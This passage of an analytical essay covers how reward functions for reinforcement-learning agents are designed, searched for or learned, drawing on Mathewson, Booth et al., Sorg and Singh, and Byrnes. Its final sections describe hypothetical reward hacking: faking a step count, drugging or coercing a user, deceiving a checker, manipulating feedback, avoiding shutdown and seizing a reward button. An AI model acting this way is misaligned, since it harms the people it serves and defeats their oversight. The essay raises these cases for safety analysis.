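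The score at the top may not need a human author. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) asks where evolution's fitness function came from. Probably nobody supplied it. Animals that leave more descendants become more common, and biologists call this fitness. In engineering, by contrast, somebody decides which agents to keep and which to delete, so people do supply the top score. But this is a fact about engineering projects that the regress argument alone does not establish.

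### What to achieve and how to achieve it

The textbook's advice to reward a chess program for winning and not for taking pieces suggests a second defence of exempting reward from the bitter lesson. The lesson is that researchers should not build in knowledge of how to do things, and a good reward contains no such knowledge.

AlphaZero, with its reward of +1, 0 or −1 at the end of a game, is the best case for this defence. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain, its network outputs a prediction v of the result z, and training reduces the squared error

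(z − v)²

If the network predicted 0.6 and the program lost, the error is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56, and training moves v towards −1 without changing z.

AlphaZero's opponent Stockfish, the 2016 computer-chess champion, judged positions by features that people had designed, including the worth of each piece on each square, mobility, trapped pieces, pawn structure, king safety and having both bishops. Engineers set the weights of these features partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. AlphaZero used a learned network instead, and overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialized chips. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish examined about 70 million.

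Learning replaced decades of human knowledge about how to win, but it did not change the definition of winning. That definition consists of three numbers, so it has none of the endless complexity that Sutton warns against building in.

The three numbers are enough partly because AlphaZero was also given the rules of chess, which specify what checkmate is and when a game is drawn. Mathewson points out that in Go, players' rule sets can disagree about the final score in rare cases, so the developers of AlphaGo and its successors had to adopt a version that a computer can always evaluate. Giving a draw a value of 0 is also a decision. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program, maximized its probability of winning, but a chess program also needs a value for a draw. A value of 0 makes a certain draw exactly as good as an even chance of winning or losing. A player who needs a win in the last round of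 a tournament would want a lower number.

Designers don't always keep to such simple rewards, even in games. When OpenAI trained a team of agents for the video game Dota 2, it tried a reward based only on winning and losing. According to the OpenAI paper that Mathewson quotes, those agents learned about ten times more slowly than the main system and stalled for a while midway. The main system's reward was a weighted mixture of game signals that Dota experts had chosen because they thought these led to winning. By the textbook's standard, that is advice about how to win. The defence therefore covers AlphaZero's reward but not the one OpenAI relied on.

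A different difficulty arose with Sony's racing agent for the game Gran Turismo, which the company wanted to be competitive and to respect the sport's rules of fair conduct. Sony's researchers called these rules important but under-specified. Fair conduct was part of the goal rather than a method for reaching it, but the researchers had no exact definition of it to copy into the reward.

This difficulty is normal outside games. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, list running a business among the tasks that have no reward function. The goal exists only in the user's intentions, and the user may understand it implicitly at best. The owner of a company could begin with profit, which also takes one line. She would then have to add that the agent must not break the law, neglect maintenance to improve this year's accounts, or drive away staff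 the company will need next year. She would also have to decide how much profit to give up to avoid each of these. The resulting reward would look more like Stockfish's list of features than AlphaZero's three numbers.

Leike and colleagues keep the textbook's distinction, calling the two parts the "What?" and the "How?", but propose that a machine learn both, the first with a reward model. They reason that machine learning already handles concepts that people cannot define, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog. Vision is one of Sutton's own examples of a field where learning beat hand-written descriptions. If "a well-run company" is a similar concept, a hand-written definition of it may fail for the same reason.

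A defender of the exemption can answer that the reward can still be short if the agent is rewarded when the owner looks at the results and is satisfied. This answer has some force, since Leike and colleagues themselves assume that for many tasks it is easier to judge an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. But the owner can't judge every step, so the agent's reward has to come from a model of her judgement, and only the instruction about whose judgement to learn remains short.

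### Whether a goal can be mistaken

The most philosophical defence of exempting reward from the bitter lesson draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that statements about what is cannot alone establish what ought to be. The bitter lesson describes how computation corrects mistaken beliefs. If researchers build a wrong theory of vowels into a speech recognizer, it gets words wrong, and recordings reveal the error. A chosen goal can't be tested this way. With more computation, the soda-can robot's designer can learn how often batteries run flat, but not whether a flat battery is as bad as losing three cans. This fits Sutton's remark to Patel that the reward function is "arbitrary".

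The argument works for someone choosing their own goals. A robot that works for somebody else is different, because what that person wants is a fact about them. If the office manager would rather lose ten cans than rescue the robot once, an engineer who sets the penalty at 3 is wrong about the manager, and evidence could reveal the mistake.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) turns this situation into a game for two players, a human and a robot. The reward at each step is

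rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world, aₜᴴ and aₜᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ (theta) stands for what the human wants. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows θ. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible values of θ and watches what the human does. Because the reward is shared, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, so neither behavior needs a separate rule.

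For the soda-can robot, θ could be the rescue penalty. Searching on a low battery was worth 1.0 with a penalty of 3, and −0.4 with a penalty of 10. Suppose waiting brings in 0.2 cans on average. A robot that thinks the two penalties equally likely expects 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.3 from searching, so it searches. Now suppose it sees the manager cross the office to plug it in, which a manager who minds rescues a lot would do 80% of the time and one who minds less would do 20% of the time. From this evidence, the robot revises its view of its own reward, raising the probability of the higher penalty from 0.5 to 0.8. Searching is now worth 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × (−0.4) = −0.12, so the robot waits.

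Hume's gap remains, but it now lies in the game's assumption that the robot should share the manager's reward. Watching the manager could never establish that the robot ought to serve her rather than, for example, the cleaner who has to work around it.

If people's wants are facts, more computation should help machines find them, and there is some evidence that it does. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) tested language models on Psych-101, a collection of data on human behaviour. Increasing training computation from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations steadily reduced prediction errors on every subtask. However, the data record what people do, which is not always what they want.

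*WorldPM* (2025) bears more directly on the question. It trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million examples of human preferences. It argues that preference modelling follows scaling laws, meaning that performance improves predictably with size and data, much as in language modelling. But it found no such trend on subjective evaluations. It attributes this to larger models being less influenced by style, while some of those evaluations favoured particular styles. If so, the larger models may have improved in a way that the evaluations did not measure. There may also have been no single preference for them to learn.

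A further obstacle to inferring what people want from their behaviour is that different wants can produce the same behaviour. Someone who loses at chess may have been trying to win and played badly, or may have been trying to lose and succeeded. Scientists usually choose the simpler of two explanations that fit the data equally well, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that this does not solve the problem. A machine also needs an assumption about how people make mistakes. Someone has to supply that assumption, so even a learned reward contains some human input that does not come from observing behaviour.

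People also disagree. Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, and nothing else about the users predicts which. A perfect reward model would learn this split, yet it could predict a single user's choice only 60% of the time. *CAPE* (2025) therefore argues that more annotators or larger reward models measure disagreement more precisely but do not resolve it. The paper is promoting a rival training method, and it probably goes too far in treating this limit as fixed, since some disagreement comes from carelessness and some disappears once a model is told which user it is serving. But where people really want incompatible things from one system, measuring the split better does not determine what the system should do.

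Leike and colleagues set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow and how to trade them off against each other, which they call the "preference payload", and limit their proposal to one agent with one user. The is–ought argument is strongest on this question. It gives people a reason to keep deciding whose wishes count, but not to write down those wishes by hand.

### Comparing agents on one scale

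Researchers have a practical reason to prefer a reward from outside. Mathewson observes that they can compare several agents fairly by the same standard when reward belongs to the environment, but not when each agent has its own reward. Suppose one robot gets +1 per can and collects 80 cans, for a total of 80. A second robot gets the same reward plus half a point for each room it visits. It collects 70 cans and visits 60 rooms, for a total of 100. The second robot has the higher total, but it has done less of what the people in the office wanted.

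The same concern affects attempts to define intelligence in general. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure called universal intelligence, which scores an agent π by its average performance over a huge range of environments:

Υ(π) = Σ w_μ V_μ(π)

V_μ(π) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and w_μ is the weight of that environment, which is larger for simpler environments. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the measure accepts only rewards from the environment because otherwise an agent that gave itself the maximum reward at every step would get a perfect score, even if it could do nothing else.

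Fair comparison therefore needs a common score for judging agents, but the agents don't have to learn from it. Stockfish was not a reinforcement-learning agent and had no reward to maximize, but its match with AlphaZero could still compare the two because both played under the same rules and were judged by the results. One could likewise rank the two robots by counting cans, whatever internal rewards they had learned from. According to *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter's measure puts no restrictions on an agent's internal workings, so an agent could receive the environment's reward and train itself on something else.

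Someone also has to choose the common scale. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the fuller account of the measure, concedes that reward is strictly an interpretation of the environment's state, and that the universe has no notion of reward for particular agents. The weights also depend on which idealized computer one uses to measure how simple an environment is, and Hibbard proved that a suitable choice can make almost any difference in score depend on a single environment. Comparability is a good reason for researchers to agree on a benchmark, but a much weaker reason to give a household robot a fixed reward, because its owner cares about having a clean house rather than how the robot ranks.

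### The exemption that survives

These replies leave a narrow exemption. Any learning process needs a standard that it did not learn, and the learner must not be able to change that standard at will. When the system works for people, somebody also has to decide whose wishes count and what to do when those wishes conflict. More computation can inform that decision but cannot make it correct.

This still allows the agent's own reward function to be learned. The bitter lesson does not apply to a hand-written reward that only states an already exact goal, as in chess. In most other work, a hand-written reward is someone's estimate of what people want, or of which signals will lead an agent to achieve it, and such estimates can be wrong.

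## The view that a hand-written reward is human knowledge that learning should replace

If most hand-written rewards are fallible estimates, they resemble the theories of speech and vision that Sutton told researchers to stop building into their systems. Kory Mathewson, a researcher at Google DeepMind, therefore wants the field to apply the bitter lesson to reward too. Experiments on how people write rewards partly support him. According to an older line of research, what makes a reward better depends on how limited the agent is.

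### Mathewson's argument

Mathewson thinks researchers often confuse how an agent should maximize a reward it is given with how to turn a loose idea of good behaviour into a reward. He calls the second question the Reward Problem. He thinks the field has put nearly all its effort into maximizing rewards and far too little into finding them.

Mathewson reads the bitter lesson as advice that people should take themselves out of the solution because they limit it. In 1945 Alan Turing wrote of a "human brake" on computing, and Mathewson sees an engineer who has to write a reward for every new task as such a brake. Hand-written rewards used to work because researchers also programmed the environments. In cart-pole, a classic exercise in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the code that simulates the pole also computes the reward for keeping it upright. Nobody programs the real world,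 so a general agent that keeps meeting new tasks there cannot count on code to supply a reward.

Mathewson's examples are well-known successes that took more human judgement than their short descriptions suggest. Besides the scoring convention in Go, they include OpenAI's Dota 2 agents, which learned about ten times faster from the experts' mixture of signals than from winning and losing alone. The experts set the signals' weights at the start, and the team adjusted them only a few times afterwards.

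The reward for Sony's racing agent needed more revision. At first the agent was rewarded for progress around the track and penalized for leaving the track, hitting a wall or losing grip. The researchers then noticed that an agent behind a fast opponent would follow it instead of passing. Suppose the agent earns 10 points for a lap behind the opponent, 10.5 for a lap in which it overtakes, and nothing if it crashes. If nine in ten attempts succeed and the rest end in a crash, an attempt is worth 0.9 × 10.5 = 9.45 points on average, so the agent stays behind. The researchers added a reward for passing. If that reward is 2 points, an attempt is worth 0.9 × 12.5 = 11.25, so the agent tries to overtake.

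These cases show that people put a lot of knowledge into rewards, but they do not all suggest that a machine should learn the reward instead. According to the bitter lesson, the Dota experts' advice would help at first, but more computation would eventually make it unnecessary. The remaining reward, for winning, would be even simpler but still hand-written. The agents trained on that reward also stalled for a while, so ten times the computation might not have been enough. The scoring convention in Go is part of the definition of the game, so learning could not show it to be mistaken. The best example for Mathewson's view is fair conduct in Gran Turismo, which nobody had defined exactly. A model trained on race stewards' decisions might well have captured it better than a list of penalties.

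Mathewson also considers where rewards could come from if people stopped writing them. Agents might propose rewards for one another, or an evolutionary process might search for them. He thinks such a search could work but might take a long time, and people would still have to judge whether the resulting behaviour was intelligent or interesting. He concludes that rewards will "continue to come from humans, as they always have". He recommends collecting human judgements on a large scale and training reward models on them. People could, for example, rank recordings of an agent or describe what the agent achieved in a recording.

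Mathewson demands that people stop designing rewards by hand, but concedes a good deal by still having them decide what counts as good. The bitter lesson then applies only to how they express that judgement, which would be through examples instead of formulas. This is compatible with the regress argument, which requires a standard from outside the learner but not a formula.

The concession does not defeat his argument. He reports an objection that asking where rewards come from is like asking where labels come from in supervised learning, where a system learns from examples paired with the right answers. He replies that labels have mostly come from people, though automatic labelling is becoming more common. The comparison supports his argument more than he points out, because the speech and vision systems that won Sutton's contests also learned largely from recordings and images that people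 had labelled. A reward model would replace the formula in much the same way that learning replaced people's rules for getting from a sound to a word, while people went on saying which word it was.

### How experts write rewards

Mathewson relies on what a few teams said about their own projects. Booth, Knox and colleagues studied the practice more systematically in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They first surveyed 24 people who had designed a reward function in the past year, 22 of whom had refined it by trial and error. Seven had changed the reward because the agent was exploiting a loophole in it, and 13 because the agent had stopped improving.

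Booth and colleagues ran their experiments on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. After a drink, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. A reward function for this task assigns a number to each combination of hunger and thirst. It could match the score, giving 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise, or it could add a hint, such as a small penalty for being thirsty.

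Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 such reward functions with the same learning algorithm under different settings. For each setting, they ranked the reward functions by the score their agents achieved. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When they changed the discount rate γ from 0.99 to 0.8, tau was 0.07, which means the two rankings put a random pair of reward functions in the same order only about 54% of the time, ignoring ties. The other changes of discount rate and a change of learning rate (how strongly each new experience alters the agent's estimates) gave values between 0.04 and 0.12.

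In one extreme case, a reward function led to about 12,600 steps without hunger over the whole of training with γ at 0.99, but about 94,300 with γ at 0.8. Booth and colleagues also compared four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions that people had written. In another extreme case, one of these functions produced about 139,000 steps without hunger with the DDQN algorithm, but only about 15,000 with A2C. The task was the same each time, so the success of these reward functions depended partly on how well they suited a particular learner. The researchers call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely and fails on new data.

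They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to train the best agent they could. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Of the 30 final rewards, 16 were wrong for at least one arrangement of the food and water, in the sense that even an agent that maximized them perfectly would not have maximized the score. One participant reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be only hungry than only thirsty. This led to the following reward:

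| Condition | Score | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Only hungry | 0 | 0.3 |
| Only thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

An agent maximizes the sum of its rewards, so the best policy under this sensible-looking order is to drink forever and never eat. Drinking at every step earns 0.3 per step. If the agent instead walks nine steps to the food without becoming thirsty, it earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way, about 10 for ten meals before thirst returns, and −9 for the walk back. That makes 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. About 83% of the participants ranked conditions in this order, and only 30% remarked that rewards accumulate.

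Overfitting was common too. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final one was correct at least when the food and water were in neighbouring corners. For 15 of them, a reward they had abandoned did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms.

The study covers only one toy task and one hour, so the exact percentages may not carry over to professional projects. It also supports the textbook's advice at least as much as it supports Mathewson. Participants could have used the plain score as the reward, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it, yet 97% of them added hints. With two of the four algorithms, the plain score did better than any other reward among the 107. The participants knew the goal but went wrong when they tried to help the agent reach it.

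In harder tasks, though, an agent may almost never succeed by chance, so a reward for success alone gives it nothing to learn from. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend defining one reward to state the task and evaluate the agent, and a second as a setting of the learning algorithm, which designers can tune like the learning rate.

### The optimal reward problem

The outer search that Singh and colleagues proposed in 2009 already separates the two. It picks the internal reward r that maximizes E[F(h)], and the Singh and colleagues paper of 2010 spells out which agent and which environments that average covers:

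r*_A = argmax_{r ∈ R_A} E_{e ~ P} [ E_{h ~ ⟨A(r), e⟩} [ F(h) ] ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- A is the agent, including its learning algorithm and all its settings, and A(r) is that agent when it learns from the reward function r.
- R_A is the set of candidate reward functions.
- P is a probability distribution over environments, and e is one environment drawn from it.
- h is the history of A(r)'s lifetime in e, and F(h) is the designer's score for it.
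- The inner E averages over chance events within a lifetime, and the outer E averages over environments.
- "argmax" picks the candidate with the highest average, which is r*_A, the optimal reward function for agent A.

For the soda-can robot, P might describe the offices that could rent it, and F might count cans. Suppose R_A contains one reward for cans alone and another that adds a bonus for visiting new rooms.

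| | Small office | Large office | Average if 70% are small | Average if 95% are small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cans alone | 400 | 200 | 340 | 390 |
| Cans and new rooms | 380 | 500 | 416 | 386 |

The bonus for new rooms wins if 70% of the offices are small but loses if 95% are, so which reward is better depends on the mix of offices. It also depends on A, as the subscript in r*_A indicates, because a robot that already explored well would benefit less from the bonus. Booth and colleagues similarly found that a reward can work well with one algorithm and badly with another.

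As long as R_A includes the reward that equals the designer's score, the optimal reward can't do worse than that one. This is true by definition, so the gain may still be small, and the search may take too much computation to be practical.

People still choose F, the candidates and P. In *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qian, Weng and Tan (2023) likewise had a program learn the reward but assumed the designer could supply an overall measure of performance.

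### Why a limited agent can need a different reward

An agent can do better on the designer's score by pursuing a different reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute this to the agent's limits. An agent may be unable to plan far ahead, remember what it has seen or represent its surroundings accurately, and a suitable internal reward can partly make up for these limits.

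For example, suppose the soda-can robot is at the left end of a corridor with six squares, and a can is at the right end, five moves away. Before each move, the robot considers every path up to a fixed number of steps, adds up the rewards along each one and takes the first step of the best path. Later rewards count slightly less, so it prefers the quicker of two routes to the can. If left and right look equally good, it picks one at random. Moving left at the left end leaves it where it is. The designer's reward is 1 for reaching the can and 0 otherwise.

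A robot that looks five steps ahead finds the path to the can and gets there in five moves. A robot that looks two steps ahead finds only rewards of zero, so it wanders. It takes 12 moves on average to come within two squares of the can, and then two more to reach it. Suppose we add a bonus of 0.3 for each new square the robot visits. From the left end, two moves to the right earn about 0.6, while any path that starts to the left earns at most 0.3. The robot that looks two steps ahead now walks straight down the corridor.

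| Steps the robot looks ahead | Moves with the designer's reward | Moves with the bonus added |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 on average | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The bonus doesn't help the robot that looks five steps ahead, and in other situations it could do harm. Suppose someone drops a can five squares behind that robot, where it has already been, and the five squares ahead are new. Going back earns about 1 and going on earns about 1.5, so the robot leaves the can behind, although it would have turned around under the designer's reward.

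Sorg and colleagues ran a larger version of this test. Their agent hunted for worms in three dead-end corridors, where it sometimes had to plan eight steps ahead to find a route to the next worm. The candidate rewards combined a reward for eating with a bonus for actions the agent had not taken recently in its current situation. An action last taken c steps ago earned a bonus proportional to 1 − 1/c, which is 0 for an immediate repeat and grows with c. The researchers chose these two terms by intuition, and the search only set their weights.

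They varied how far ahead the agent could plan, from 0 to 9 steps. With 0 steps, the agent ignored all rewards and moved at random, so no reward could help. With 8 or more, the designer's reward was already optimal. In between, the internal reward helped considerably, and sometimes made up for two or more steps of planning.

The general pattern follows from how one defines an unlimited agent. In terms of the designer's average score:

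limited agent with the designer's reward ≤ limited agent with the best internal reward ≤ unlimited agent with the designer's reward = unlimited agent with the best internal reward

As Sorg (2011) explains in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, an unlimited agent that pursues the designer's score already behaves as well as possible by that score, so a different reward cannot improve its behavior.

### What more computation would change

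Sutton's essay assumes that computation keeps getting cheaper. If it does, agents will plan further and model the world better, and this case for a searched internal reward should weaken. This is a little awkward for anyone who wants to extend the bitter lesson to reward, because the trend behind the lesson would gradually remove one of the main reasons for doing so. A searched bonus for new squares would then be a temporary aid, like the Dota experts' weights.

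How soon this happens depends on the agent's limit. In another experiment by Sorg and colleagues, the agent could plan as far ahead as it liked, but it could not distinguish between two squares inside a dark room. With the designer's reward, it kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. It ate 0.014 worms per step. The best internal reward penalized places where the agent's predictions were poor, so the agent took the long way around and ate 0.090. A better memory would have solved this problem where more planning would not, but it also requires more computation.

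How limited an agent is also depends on its task. A robot that looks five steps ahead can see the whole of a six-square corridor but only a small part of a sixty-square one. If people use each gain in computation to attempt harder tasks, their agents may stay in the range where an internal reward helps. Sorg expects agents in the real world to remain limited because the world is too large to model or learn exactly.

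Sometimes the agent is short of experience, and a faster computer does not give it more. Sorg tested this with an agent that could eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or use them as bait to catch fish worth 1.0 each. Eating worms was easy to learn. Learning to fish took about 12,000 steps, because the agent had to carry a worm past several barriers without eating it. Sorg then searched for the best internal reward for lifetimes between 1,000 and 50,000 steps.

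For lifetimes between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly penalized eating fish, although the designer valued one fish the same as 25 worms. An agent with so little time could learn to fish but would not live long enough to benefit. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward penalized eating worms and favoured fish. Agents that learned from the designer's values took up fishing only when their lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps.

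Computation can sometimes substitute for experience. A Go program can play millions of games against itself in simulation, but a health agent has to wait months to see whether its advice worked. In principle, an agent with enough computing power could also learn as much as possible from each observation by considering every environment it might be in. Sorg therefore treats slow learning as a computational limit too. But such an agent has to start with some idea of which environments are likely, which computation alone does not provide.

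A searched reward can carry some of that knowledge from one agent's lifetime to the next. In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, food was always in boxes, but their locations varied between environments. The best reward encouraged agents to open boxes, and each agent then learned where its own boxes were. This seems to be the most durable reason to search for an internal reward, since it would still apply to an agent with a very fast computer but little time to learn.

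All of this assumes that the designer's score is right. Sorg sets aside the problem of working out what the designer wants, giving the example of a self-driving car that drives on the shoulder because nobody told it not to. More computation makes that problem worse. With the hunger-and-thirst reward that favoured endless drinking, a weak learner might still sometimes go to the food, but a perfect one would never leave the water. As agents improve, they may need less guidance from the reward, but it may become more important that the reward matches what people want.

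## The view that people will keep writing rewards because searching for them costs too much

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, agrees with Mathewson that the field neglects the question of what to reward. Unlike Mathewson, he expects programmers to keep writing rewards, because a full-scale search for them would cost more than anyone can pay. He also believes that every reward proposed so far would make a sufficiently powerful agent dangerous. These claims are separate. A cheap way to search would refute his forecast without making the rewards safe, and people could keep writing rewards by hand without any disaster.

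### How much depends on a few lines of code

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes describes the reward function as a tiny part of an agent's code with a massive influence on what the agent ends up doing. If a programmer swaps AlphaZero's +1 for winning with its −1 for losing, the same program learns to lose. Trying to lose the board game Reversi against a good opponent amounts to a different game, which the program would presumably master too. Yet Byrnes says that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest is about how to maximize it.

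The Reversi example shows that the reward matters, but not that it is hard to write, since both versions are short and exact. Another of Byrnes's examples comes closer to showing why writing one is hard. A penalty for lying sounds like a better idea than a penalty for getting caught lying, but the two are the same in code because a program can only punish the lies it detects. Suppose an agent gains 2 points from each false report and loses 5 if a checker catches it, which happens 60% of the time. A false report is then worth 2 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 on average, so the agent has a reason to stop. But if the agent learns which false reports the checker misses, it can gain the full 2 points from each of those.

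### The price of a full-scale search

Byrnes treats innate drives, such as hunger and the dislike of pain, as the human brain's reward function, which evolution found by an outer search. He thinks AI developers can't copy this method because even one large training run is expensive, and a search could need millions or billions of them. He therefore expects developers to write the learning algorithm and the reward function as readable code and to search only for the best values of a few numbers in it.

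Suppose training a large agent costs $100 million and training a small version of it costs $1,000.

| Plan | Cost of the search | Total, including a large agent trained on the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Try 1,000,000 rewards on large agents | $100 trillion | $100 trillion |
| Try 1,000,000 rewards on small agents | $1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Try 10,000 rewards on small agents | $10 million | $110 million |
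| Try 10,000 on small agents, then the best 10 on large ones | $1.01 billion | $1.01 billion |

The first plan would cost roughly what the whole world economy produces in a year. The falling price of computing, which is the trend behind the bitter lesson, would not help much because developers tend to spend the savings on bigger training runs. A company that spends a third of its computing budget on its largest run can afford only three runs of that size, however cheap its chips become.

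The arithmetic also explains why Byrnes expects developers to search over only a few numbers. A reward with three weights and five possible settings for each has 125 versions, while one with twenty weights has about 95 trillion. A good search algorithm tries only a small fraction of the versions, but it still has a much larger space to search with twenty weights.

The plans that use small agents need a manageable amount of compute, but they only work if a reward that suits a small agent also suits a large one. Two results give reason to doubt this. In Sorg's fishing experiment, a reward that suited short-lived agents would have steered longer-lived ones away from the fish that the designer valued most. Booth and colleagues found that a reward's rank depended heavily on the learner's settings. A team could check for this problem by searching with agents of two or three sizes and seeing whether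 the same rewards rank highest each time.

Byrnes supports his argument by estimating, from a 2020 estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, that evolution used about a quadrillion times the computation needed to train GPT-5. But evolution was also shaping bodies, senses and learning algorithms, and it relied on random mutation. A search that varies only the reward and chooses its candidates sensibly should need far less computation, so we can learn little from his figure about the minimum required.

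### Cheaper ways to find a reward

Recent experiments have searched for rewards using far fewer than a million candidates. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) describes a system that proposes several rewards at a time, trains an agent on each and uses the results to propose better ones. The standard version needed between 40 and 128 training runs, plus a final one. Another version, tested on a set of text-based household tasks, used 80 short runs that together took as much computation as 8 full-length runs. At $100 million for a full-length run, a search of that size would cost $800 million. Only a few companies could pay that, but it is far less than the $100 trillion that a million full-length runs would cost.

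These tasks were small, and finding a reward for running a company might take many more candidates. The paper suggests searching with a small model before training a large one, as in the cheaper plans above, but does not test this.

Another way to save money is to reject most candidates without training anything. *EvoNav* (2026), a system for robot navigation, first ranks a set of possible paths by simple rules, which put success above progress and progress above collisions. It then checks whether each candidate reward would rank the paths similarly. This takes only minutes of CPU time per round, and only the better candidates go on to slower, more faithful tests. But the saving comes partly from human knowledge, because the rules already describe good navigation. For a task that nobody can describe this way, the first stage would have no ranking to compare candidates against.

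Language models can also write the candidate rewards. Their proposals usually make some sense from the start, so the search wastes fewer runs than random mutation would. If this becomes normal practice, Byrnes will have been right that rewards are readable code but wrong that people write them. This kind of search still benefits from more compute. *R²E* (2026) assigned its proposers different roles, such as exploring new reward structures or cautiously refining good ones, and found that more candidates made its search stronger.

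An AI system can run the whole search, as in *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), where an AI agent decides which rewards to try. But each candidate reward still needs its own agent, trained from scratch. In three of the tasks, training and testing took 42, 61 and 72 minutes on average. At an hour each, one machine could test 100 candidates in about four days, but a million would take 114 years. Automating AI research would therefore reduce the work of coming up with ideas and engineering them before it reduced the time needed for training. *PACEvolve++* (2026), which used AI to search for better programs of other kinds, had the same problem. Testing each candidate meant training a model, which made it impractical to repeat the experiments or run them for longer.

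The argument that searching for rewards takes too much computation is weakest against methods that learn a reward during a single training run. The Capture the Flag agents, a population of 30, adjusted their internal rewards as they trained. Fitting a reward model to human judgements also doesn't require training a new agent for each possible model. Silver and Sutton's two-level proposal, in which user feedback adjusts the reward while the agent works, would likewise need only one long run. Byrnes therefore can't dismiss the proposal as needing too much computation, and he objects to it on safety grounds.

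### The objection to the two-level proposal

Byrnes set out this objection in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). In his example, the reward network sets weights for perhaps 100 signals, such as the user's body mass index or a company's profits, and the user guides it by pressing a "good" or a "bad" button. He argues that every combination of weights would lead a powerful agent to behave dangerously. If so, a better way of setting the weights would not solve the problem.

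The fitness assistant, whose honest routines earned at most 33 points, is an example of what Byrnes means. He points out that an agent could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. At one point per thousand steps, a reading of 100,000 steps would earn the agent 100 points from steps alone. If the network responded by ignoring steps, the agent could drug the user to raise the sleep score. A strong enough agent could also force the user to exercise or to press "good".

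Silver and Sutton allow in a footnote that the human feedback itself could be the overall objective. Byrnes thinks this would not help, because the agent could then force or manipulate people into giving better feedback. He expects other learning procedures inside the reward function to change how the agent cheats, but not to stop it from cheating.

The logic is sound, and it applies to any outer search, since a search can only return one of its candidates. It is less certain that every candidate is dangerous. Byrnes says the 100 weights are his guess at what a vague description means. Silver and Sutton's network takes in all of the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, so it could express far more than a weighted list. It might learn to give no reward for steps recorded on a paint shaker.

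Byrnes's broader argument covers this richer network too. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. He thinks almost all published reward functions are behaviorist, and a network that sees only interactions would be too. In his view, they all share the problem with lying, because misbehaviour that nobody notices goes unpunished and the agent learns to avoid getting caught. Human compassion seems to work differently. Someone offered a small treat to secretly destroy a distant planet would refuse, because just thinking about its inhabitants' suffering feels bad. Byrnes suspects that a safe reward would also have to respond to what the agent is thinking. Nobody yet knows how to write one that does this reliably, and his claim that behaviorist rewards must fail rests on examples, not a proof.

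### Replies from Sutton and from readers

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and Byrnes answered there. Elsewhere, Sutton has rejected the idea that people should control AI systems at all. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 event where Sutton argued that it may one day be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy. He told IBM, in an interview published in Japanese, that people should raise AI systems like children instead of programming them to match human values. Children, he said, take on values such as fairness when adults show them.

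Byrnes answers that somebody has to write the reward function, because there is no neutral default that would leave an agent free. He doesn't think this takes away an agent's freedom, any more than people lose theirs because evolution gave them innate drives. In his view, children respond to a kind upbringing partly because they are born with drives that make other people's approval feel good, and an agent without such drives could learn how kindness works without caring about anyone. This is a good reply to the idea that upbringing could replace the reward, but it doesn't address Sutton's further suggestion that people should eventually give up control.

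One reader of the post suggested that Silver might defend himself by saying that the proposal is incomplete, but researchers will have time to improve it before agents can do irreparable harm. Byrnes accepts that trial and error works well today, when developers can train an agent, switch it off if they don't like what it does, and change the reward. He expects this to fail once an agent can plan around the chance of being switched off, much as a person packs a lunch when the cafeteria might be closed. The disagreement is largely about whether serious failures will show up while people can still correct them.

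Another reader thought reward hacking would hold back the agents' abilities first. AlphaZero could become superhuman because nobody can cheat at the rules of chess. An AI scientist rewarded for impressive papers might learn to write papers that look good but are wrong, and its developers would have to solve that problem before they got a powerful scientist. Byrnes replied that a simple reward button would be enough for many profitable jobs. The owner could tell an agent to earn a billion dollars and press the button only once the money was safely in the bank. This would work until the agent could seize the button.

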